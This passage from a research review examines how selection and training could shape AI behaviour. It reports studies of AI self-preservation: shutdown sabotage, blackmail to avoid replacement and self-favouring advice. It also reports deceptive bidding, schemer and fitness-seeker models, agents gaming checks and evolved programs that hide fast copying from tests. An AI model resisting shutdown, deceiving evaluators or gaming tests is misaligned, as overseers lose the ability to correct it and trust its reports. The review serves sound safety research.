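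That version drew beliefs from three clusters. One was beneficial, one was roughly neutral, and one was harmful but looked as good in tests as the beneficial one. In runs without mutation, when the harmful cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, 31.8 per cent of the final population was deceptive. Selection may not explain the whole increase. The average neutral belief had a true value only just above zero, so some neutral beliefs probably did slight harm and counted as deceptive from the start.

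Eicher also tested several remedies. When evaluators became better at recognising true value, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when this was the only remedy used. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher concludes that test scores also improved significantly, but the comparison in the paper showed no significant improvement. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so two may be enough to get the same result.

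All these results depend on the assumed correlation between test scores and true value. The program models "better evaluators" by raising this correlation over time. The simulation also assumes that a harmful belief never causes a model to lose users. Eicher did not measure beliefs in real models, and the paper's statistical tests only compare one simulation with another.

### Helping people as insurance

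The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea with a model in which an AI instance can either help people or be "self-directed". An instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model. An instance that helps gives up a fraction c of the resources that it could have used to produce more copies. Each lineage inherits a probability of helping.

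In each generation there is a probability p of a shock, such as a fault in shared weights or infrastructure, that hits every instance in the lineage at once. Afterwards, people restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If people offer repairs but no other rewards, and s is more than one half, selection favours helping a fraction f* of the time:

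f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Here r is 2s − 1, h_A is the lineage's ability to repair itself, and h_H is the amount of repair that people provide. f* is zero if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second term reduces that value because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake, and the third because the lineage can restore itself.

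Suppose that shocks occur in 2 per cent of generations, helping uses 10 per cent of resources, people never make mistakes and the lineage can't repair itself. Then f* is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. A lineage that never helped would die out in the first shock, because nobody would restore it. A lineage that always helped would recover fully but grow more slowly between shocks, so after 49 normal generations and one shock it would be about a thirteenth the size of one that helped 20 per cent of the time.

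Butler's argument is therefore incomplete, because dependence on people isn't enough for selection to favour helping them. If people restored helpful and self-directed instances equally often, the helpful ones would give something up by helping and gain no advantage over the others. With the same figures, selection favours not helping at all if people choose correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time. Even if people always choose correctly, selection favours not helping once the AI's own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

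This insurance can also lose its value. If self-repair becomes a more efficient way to prepare for shocks than helping people, selection abruptly starts to favor it. A growing AI population can also leave a limited human repair service with too little capacity for each system. And people may stop checking which instances are helpful, because checking is costly and everyone shares the benefits. Lo and Zhao model this last possibility as competition between inherited types of people, which leaves out that governments can use taxes to pay for checking.

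More fundamentally, the model assumes that helping people reduces the number of copies an AI lineage leaves, but a present-day assistant earns the money for more copies partly by serving customers. The model can represent these payments as extra resources in normal times. If they favour helpful instances enough to offset the loss from helping, selection favours always helping. For example, if helping reduces an instance's normal yield by 10 per cent and helpful instances are identified with 80 per cent accuracy, a reward of about 17 per cent of normal yield is enough. The insurance argument is more relevant to benefits that nobody pays for, or to AI systems that can earn resources without helping anyone.

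Even if selection favours some helping, AI systems may not help enough for people to survive. In one set of simulations, the level of helping started below the 32 per cent that people needed in the long run. A larger human population could provide more repair and so make helping more worthwhile, but the AI population was growing too. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, which differed only in their random shocks, human growth raised the level of helping above 32 per cent within ten human generations. Early shocks could help people by slowing the AI population's growth. The model also implies that an AI population unable to repair itself would not drive people to extinction, because it would collapse as the number of people repairing it fell.

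Lo and Zhao did not measure any of these quantities in real AI systems. They describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts".

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

People can also influence selection by restricting the systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI. One helps people, one is openly self-directed, one pretends to be helpful, and one copies itself outside human control. In their example, helping reduces an AI's offspring by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the helpful and openly self-directed instances. The table shows how many offspring each type leaves, where 1 is the number for a self-directed AI that receives no penalty.

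| Penalty (share of offspring lost) | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful AIs do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty lets openly self-directed AIs do better, while a stronger one lets pretenders do better because it hurts the helpful AIs that evaluators misjudge. If evaluators misjudged helpful AIs 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, and nothing else changed, helpful AIs would do best even under the maximum penalty.

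If people make AIs helpful by controlling them, the helpfulness may not last after control ends. If helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5 per cent, shocks are rare and people treat all AIs alike, the ratio of helpful to self-directed AIs would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value within 50 AI generations, which in this example is one human generation. The decline can also be much slower. In three sets of simulations where selection still favoured some helping, AIs helped at least 87 per cent of the time on average during the first human generation after control ended. Selection favoured helping only 20 to 48 per cent of the time, but populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. Good behaviour soon after people lost control would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

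### Faster adaptation, and the wrong target

How fast a population changes also depends on whether its members can learn and experiment. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, consider an environment with two states, in which an individual leaves offspring only if its action suits the current state. If the first state occurs 60 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 60 per cent of its members choose the action that suits that state. If they all did, the lineage would die out the first time the second state occurred.

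They measure how badly a lineage is adapted by its "growth regret", the growth it loses by choosing the first action a fraction f of the time when the best fraction is p:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their main example, the best fraction suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. Lo and Zhao then compare three ways of adapting:

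- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed and the better-adapted lineage has to spread. Reducing the population's growth regret to 1 per cent of its starting value takes about 145 generations.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the same reduction takes about 22 generations.
- In agent-directed evolution, an AI also creates variants of itself, and an outside evaluator picks the best one. This takes about 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

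Darwinian evolution is slow in this model mainly because the best behaviour is very rare at first. With its average advantage, the better-adapted lineage needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. Learning avoids this wait by improving the rest of the population.

This ranking depends largely on the assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant the AI creates moves in the right direction, so searching can only help. In this example, learning outpaces natural selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, and they set it to close 10 per cent. Their speeds come from 200,000 simulated histories, not from observations of AI systems.

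If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, a faster search leads the AI to that behaviour sooner. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that evolves coding agents. One of its agents got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the check relied on. This also shows a limit of Harris's proposal, since an automated test gives an AI no reason to deceive people but can still reward cheating.

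In the model, natural selection eventually corrects a wrong target, because lineages with the best behaviour still leave more offspring. But the correction is slowest when the target is almost right. If the evaluator aims for 0.55 when the best fraction is 0.6, the better-adapted lineage has a growth advantage of only about 0.005 per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. In this model, the best behaviour is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, so the correction would benefit people only if growth depended on what is good for them.

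## Experiments that put populations of AI agents under selection

In a mathematical model, the author decides how each trait affects the number of copies, whereas an experiment on working AI systems can measure this effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for money, removed those that went bankrupt and replaced them with altered copies of profitable ones.

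### A market of twenty agents

Each run began with 20 agents that all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to answer the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents had no calculator, only a tool for submitting an answer.

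Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the token market, there was no fine for errors, but each token (a word or part of a word) of output cost one unit. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The program then picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" to make a replacement. This meets Lewontin's three conditions, because prompts vary, new prompts resemble their parents, and profitable agents leave more copies.

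To break even, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent was right 37 per cent of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so it lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a control in which success made no difference. The table gives the averages.

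| | Accuracy market | Token market | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

These changes took very few generations. Over 25 rounds, the program replaced about 50 agents per run in the token market and fewer than 20 in the accuracy market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Much of the change may therefore have come from selection among the initial prompts, plus a few rewrites, rather than from long cumulative selection. Selection in the token market was also incomplete, since the average agent in the last round still used 160 tokens and lost 60 units.

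No agent learned anything during a run. The researchers did not tell the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and each kept the same prompt for as long as it lasted. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. Only the mix of prompts changed, much as resistant RNA molecules became common in Spiegelman's test tubes. Scheming cannot explain the change, because no agent had the information it would have needed.

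### A trait that nobody priced

Accuracy fell in the token market even though a right answer earned exactly as much there as a wrong one. It fell because accuracy and token use are correlated traits. A language model does long multiplication much better if it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was also about 0.8 within each market and within the control, so it came from the model rather than from selection.

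The Price equation shows how selection on one trait can change the average value of another. Suppose half of the agents answer briefly and are right 10 per cent of the time, while the rest work at length and are right 60 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is 35 per cent. If the brief agents leave 1.5 copies each and the others leave 0.5, three quarters of the next population will be brief, and average accuracy will fall to 22.5 per cent. The covariance between accuracy and copies is −0.125, although accuracy has no effect on how many copies an agent leaves.

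The evolved prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what selection favoured. Late prompts in the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word", while late prompts in the accuracy market include "Double-check your calculations".

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the brief, useless agents of the token market to the selfish AIs that Hendrycks describes. The agents fit his broad definition of selfishness, which doesn't require intent, because they lasted longer at their customers' expense. But these customers were unusual in that they paid for any answer and never checked it. Adding fines to the token charge could have changed the result. Based on average figures from the last rounds, a fine of more than about 340 units would have made the accurate agents more profitable than the brief ones, even though the accurate agents used nearly three times as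 many tokens. The experiment is therefore most relevant to work that customers can't or don't check.

The researchers chose arithmetic because the link between tokens and accuracy was already well known, so a careful designer could have predicted the collapse. Unknown links would be harder to guard against. Pilgrim and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to write insecure code made them behave badly in other ways. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose a similar link between traits when they suggest that resistance to control might come with intelligence. The market experiment shows that selection can change a correlated trait in AI agents within a few generations, but it gives no evidence that resistance to control is correlated with intelligence.

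### What changed without selection

Prompts can also change because of how the model rewrites them. If Claude tends to add advice about working carefully whenever it varies a prompt, accuracy will rise even if successful agents are no more likely to be copied. Biologists call this mutation bias, which the control was designed to detect. In each round of the control, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen parents.

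Accuracy in the control rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having run 12 tests. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by luck. The p-value was 0.039 before the correction, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. The correction raised it to 0.117, above the usual limit of 0.05. With only ten runs, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there was no bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues say that they cannot rule bias out.

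The control weakens the evidence of selection from the accuracy market. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in that market, but it also rose by 29 points without selection. Final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the control (p = 0.041), but token use was not (p = 0.212). The token market gives much stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy and token use both fell there, while both tended to rise in the control.

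Finding out where rewriting alone leads would require longer runs. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a suitable method for computer programs. A language model alters a program 300 times in a row, and the experimenters accept every valid change, so any trend comes from the rewriting rather than selection.

### Cooperation over ten generations

An older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), used selection to study how agents treat one another. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. All the agents end up with more if everyone gives, but each does better in the short run by keeping what it has. The same two agents never met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in its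 last turn as a donor, and how its earlier partners had behaved.

After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions for themselves. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models current in 2024. Average wealth rose over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of its first-generation strategies started with a gift of 40 per cent, while one from the tenth generation started with 62 per cent and had detailed rules for punishing stinginess. A GPT-4o strategy from the first generation started at 20 per cent, and one from the tenth at 6 per cent.

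Even with Claude, cooperation failed in two of the five runs. The average gift in the first generation was 44 per cent in one of those runs and 47 per cent in the other, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to succeed, but five runs are too few to establish this.

They also let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. The option appeared to help the Claude populations, which hardly ever used it. The Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished one another in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

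So the same rules of survival can have opposite effects on different models. The experiment also supports part of Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity by showing that cooperation can spread among AIs that gain from one another's help. It doesn't show that they would cooperate with people who had nothing to offer them. Vallinder and Hughes add that cooperation between AIs can be harmful, for example if agents for rival firms agree to manipulate prices.

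It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. The game's instructions told the agents to maximise their resources and said that the best-performing half would survive, so a new agent could reason about which strategy would succeed. The experiment also had no control without selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This mutation bias could explain part of the difference between the models, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues added their control.

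### Training and self-revision

Competition can also change AI systems when no population reproduces, and it can change which systems people use without changing the systems themselves. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users choose among seven fixed models. Two other experiments are often cited as evidence that competition makes AI deceptive. In one, researchers trained models to win over audiences, and in the other, agents rewrote their own instructions.

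El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then adjusted the model's weights to make messages like the winner more likely. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The messages competed, but each model was a single lineage with no rivals, and the number of copies of it made no difference.

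The trained models won more often. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5 per cent of the time. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But harmful content became more common in nine of ten cases (five kinds of content for each model), although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

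In the paper's tests, training for popularity raised the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, a relative increase of 188.6 per cent. The same training reduced Llama's share from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Training for popularity can therefore make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always do so, and most posts from both models contained no disinformation.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities. In one scenario, the first bidder could meet the budget but not the deadline, and the second had the opposite problem. GPT-4o played the client and chose the winner from the bidders' statements alone. A separate copy of GPT-4o compared those statements with the private descriptions and counted the false claims.

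After one session, an agent considered why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. Win rates then rose sharply. Among agents whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's rose from 6 to 48 per cent and Qwen3-Max's from 8 to 44 per cent. But two evenly matched bidders would each win about half the time, so the starting rates are oddly low and the size of the improvement is hard to interpret.

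Self-revision did not create the deception either. Under the same instructions, the six models already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before revising themselves. Afterwards, they were better at winning and made at least one false claim in 90 to 98 per cent of sessions. False claims also appeared in a larger share of turns, rising from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5, for example.

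Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing that would require a population in which honest and deceptive agents left different numbers of copies, but in their experiment each agent revised its instructions once and left no descendants. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, agents advised to compete honestly also won often, and Gemini won every time. But the auditor counted more false claims per session from some of these agents than from agents without the advice, so this was a poor test of honesty. Harris's model, in which selection favours deception that leads to more copies, still hasn't been tested in an experiment where agents are copied at different rates.

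### Programs that concealed their speed

Researchers in digital evolution, the study of evolving programs, have seen selection produce something that looks like deception. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from the field, including one about Charles Ofria's work with self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

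Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The tests always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs but copy quickly otherwise. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, as in normal operation. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy faster afterwards. He solved the problem by following each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

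The programs had no concept of a test and no wish to survive. Selection produced the concealment directly from random changes, which weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness. This required only a predictable test, heritable variation, many generations and an advantage for programs that behaved differently outside the test. Ofria's successful remedy would make sense for AI systems too, since it relied on what the programs did in normal operation.

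### Who does the copying, and whether anything wants to survive

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market could not reproduce on their own. The experimenters' program determined which agents were bankrupt, selected the parents and triggered the copying. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a search method in which a program breeds candidate solutions according to a score. The design also resembles a company dropping its unprofitable agents and copying the prompts of the others, so it is a reasonable model of AI under human control, but it is not evidence about feral AI.

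*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that copy themselves with heritable variation, starting from code that a much larger model wrote. The simplest of them already copied itself too well to show whether selection could improve it, so the experimenters deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population. People still supply the first design and the computers, but selection can act on how well the models copy themselves.

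In the market, selection also changed only the prompts. Claude's weights, and any dispositions that training had given it, stayed the same throughout. A prompt can bring out one of a model's existing abilities, such as working step by step, but a different prompt can immediately reverse the effect. El and Zou changed weights, but through training rather than selection among models. Neither experiment shows what many generations of selection among differently trained models would do to their goals.

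The market also could not have revealed a survival drive. An agent could affect its balance only through its answer and the text it wrote while working it out. It had no way to avoid removal, copy itself or harm a rival, and no information that would have given it a reason to. A prompt that told its agent to stay alive at all costs would have had no advantage unless it also happened to improve the arithmetic or shorten the output.

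One experiment measured behaviour that looks like self-preservation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where moving and waiting used up energy, and agents died when they ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

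In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The GPT-4.1 and Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 17 per cent. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials for each model, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. A tendency that depends this much on the prompt's wording is hard to describe as a general survival drive.

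In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the route led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. Refusing is also ambiguous, because an agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure, so it might stay alive only to finish the task.

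None of the agents in these tests had evolved by selection. They ran on ordinary commercial models, and Masumori and Ikegami attribute their behaviour to what the models learned from their training text. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini agents did reproduce, and their numbers grew quickly while energy was plentiful. But they all ran on the same model and began with identical prompts, so selection had no inherited differences in their instructions to act on. To test whether selection strengthens a survival drive, an experimenter could give such agents different prompts, pass those prompts to their offspring with changes, and compare the result with a population in which deaths and births were random.

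## What training selects for, and tests for a drive to survive

Present-day AI models got their behaviour from training, which some writers take as a reason not to expect a survival drive in them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured whatever helped them survive and breed, including intelligence. In their view, AI systems have no such history and so had no need to evolve the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

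Zador and LeCun also argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, and does not by itself make an animal want to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, presumably about as intelligent, fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. This is fair evidence that intelligence need not bring a wish to dominate. It has less bearing on whether intelligence brings a drive to survive, since elephants of both sexes try to stay alive.

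The argument rules out only a survival drive inherited from ancestors that survived. Omohundro argues that AIs will protect themselves as a means to other goals "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise", a reply that Boudry and Friederich mention but leave outside the scope of their paper. Language models also learn from text written by people, who did evolve.

### What training rewards

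*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) gives a fuller account of how training differs from natural selection. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, points out that living things had to keep themselves alive to pass on their genes, whereas gradient descent only lowers the error on training tasks. Developers likewise keep the architectures, training procedures and data that produce useful systems, and neither process rewards a system for its own survival.

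An animal that dies young contributes nothing to the next generation, whereas a half-trained model's error, even a large one, supplies the information for the next adjustment. It is also often unclear what would survive. One product may use dozens of models for a single task, and many copies of a model may share updates based on their combined experience, so that knowledge passes from one version to the next without any individual surviving.

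Drexler concludes that AI systems by default have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role. He adds that Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about goals without acting on any.

He allows that some systems could come to preserve themselves through reinforcement learning, imitation of people, a design that maintains their goals, or economic pressure on AI systems and the companies that run them. He thinks developers can deal with these cases because each depends on particular conditions. He argues that using reinforcement learning to train a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. That seems right between games, but a system can lose points if it is switched off during one.

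Suppose a model earns one point for finishing a set of maths problems and nothing otherwise, and that it solves every set unless it stops for a shutdown notice, which appears in one practice run in 20. A model that always stops when told to will average 0.95 points, while one that gets round the notice will average 1. Training would push the parameters towards getting round it, even though the score doesn't include survival. If stopping on request also earned the point, both models would average 1 and this pressure would disappear. Real training may rarely include shutdown notices, but it includes plenty of error messages and missing files, and a model that has learned to get past those might treat a shutdown notice the same way.

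### Different motives with the same training record

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, covers such cases more generally. It concerns "cognitive patterns", the patterns of computation inside an AI that drive its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it, or leads developers to deploy the AI that contains it. To predict what will drive a deployed AI, one asks which patterns would do most, through their behaviour in training, to get themselves selected. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds:

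- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges are bundles of separate aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as passing tests and flattering the user.

Suppose developers score a coding agent by running its programs on a fixed set of tests, and the agent writes the expected answers straight into the program whenever that would let it pass. A kludge would do this because it aims to make tests pass. A fitness-seeker that wants reward would do it for the score. A schemer would do it because a low score might keep it out of use, and it needs to be in use to gain power later.

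The developers then deploy the agent and ask it to write software for monitoring the next model. The kludge makes the tests pass, perhaps with poor code. The fitness-seeker does whatever will get the best mark, which could include faking the result. The schemer may weaken the monitoring if it expects not to be caught.

The developers can't tell from the training record which of these they have. If they had thought a kludge 70 per cent likely, a fitness-seeker 20 per cent and a schemer 10 per cent, a thousand cases of cheating would not change those estimates, because cheating is equally likely under all three motives. The estimates could change only if the developers observed the system in a situation where the motives lead to different behaviour.

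The closest match to Berglas's AI is a fitness-seeker whose final goal is influence in deployment. The model shows how training could favour such a goal without a population of competing AIs, but it equally allows for a kludge that has no preference about being replaced. The follow-up also says the model leaves out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which may be the main cause of its motives. The motives of AIs with better memory and more contact with one another might also change after release, much as culture has changed what people want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise warns that an AI that starts out selfish but unambitious could develop long-term aims during deployment, for instance through context shared with other copies.

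Not every unintended motive is dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some of them to human hunger, which is now fairly cheap to satisfy. These motives become dangerous when an AI's best way to satisfy them is to escape its developers' control, so the paper proposes satisfying them before that happens.

### Tests in which a model faces shutdown

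In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. The model counted as complying if it made that request immediately. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

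| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

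The 7 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because this definition of compliance is strict. Saving the answers or trying to submit them early counted as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. But some of the failures in the version with a warning included attempts to disable the shutdown.

The threat of being wiped is the most informative part, because a survival drive would be most likely to appear there. There were no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce no failures only about one time in 20. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clearer instructions.

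Palisade's follow-up also tried clearer instructions, but these did not completely stop the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test and found that it worked less well than theirs. They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they do not rule out a mild preference against being shut down. They conclude that the models' behaviour depends so much on the wording that this test can't measure such a preference.

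### Tests in which a model faces replacement

Experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 are harder to explain by unclear instructions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls that some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and its planned replacement had the same priorities but worked better. Most models still blackmailed the user, according to a passage from Anthropic's report that a reader quoted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the assurance about the new system, or simply made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected that the causes were a mixture of a wish for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

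Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of cases, but that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never do so in this evaluation. This resembles domestication more than selection for survival, because the developers disliked the behaviour and trained later models not to show it. A perfect score on a famous test is weaker evidence of how models behave in other situations, since a model may recognise the test. Lynch and colleagues describe newer failures in other scenarios, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

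Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent advice rather than dramatic acts. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored up to five percentage points higher on standard tests. Each model made every decision twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The scores were the same both times, so an impartial adviser would give the same answer. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one and installing the new system when it played the new one.

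Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. The highest was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4 that does not reason before answering, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random answers can't explain these results. They would produce a rate of 25 per cent, but they would also produce the opposite reversal 25 per cent of the time, and that reversal was extremely rare. Biased models often brought up switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they were in the role of the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they were in the role of the new one.

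This might still be ordinary advocacy, since a model that argues for whatever product it is playing would have a high rate even if the product were not an AI system. Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role, in which the model judged two systems from outside. Its choices in that role agreed more with those it made as the new system than with those it made as the old one. But the new system did score better, so an advocate for it would tend to agree with a neutral judge anyway. A better control would cast the model as the seller of some other product.

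A low rate doesn't always show good judgement either. In a version with real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been replaced in both cases, so something like brand loyalty fits this result better than a fear of replacement does.

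### Four explanations for the resistance

One explanation is instrumental reasoning, in which a model resists in order to finish its task. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave an argument of this kind when asked whether Claude has a survival instinct. He had earlier said of such systems, "They want to survive like we do." The maths test results fit the instrumental explanation well, because all three models complied once they had submitted their answers and had no task left to finish.

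The results on replacement fit this explanation less well. If models resist because they have worked out that survival is useful, more reasoning should make them resist more, but in Migliarini and colleagues' test it reduced resistance. The rate for one Qwen model was 76.6 per cent in the ordinary version and 33.2 per cent in the version that reasons at length. Some of that difference may come from models realising they were being tested. When the researchers told the reasoning version that it was being evaluated, its rate fell further, to 19.7 per cent.

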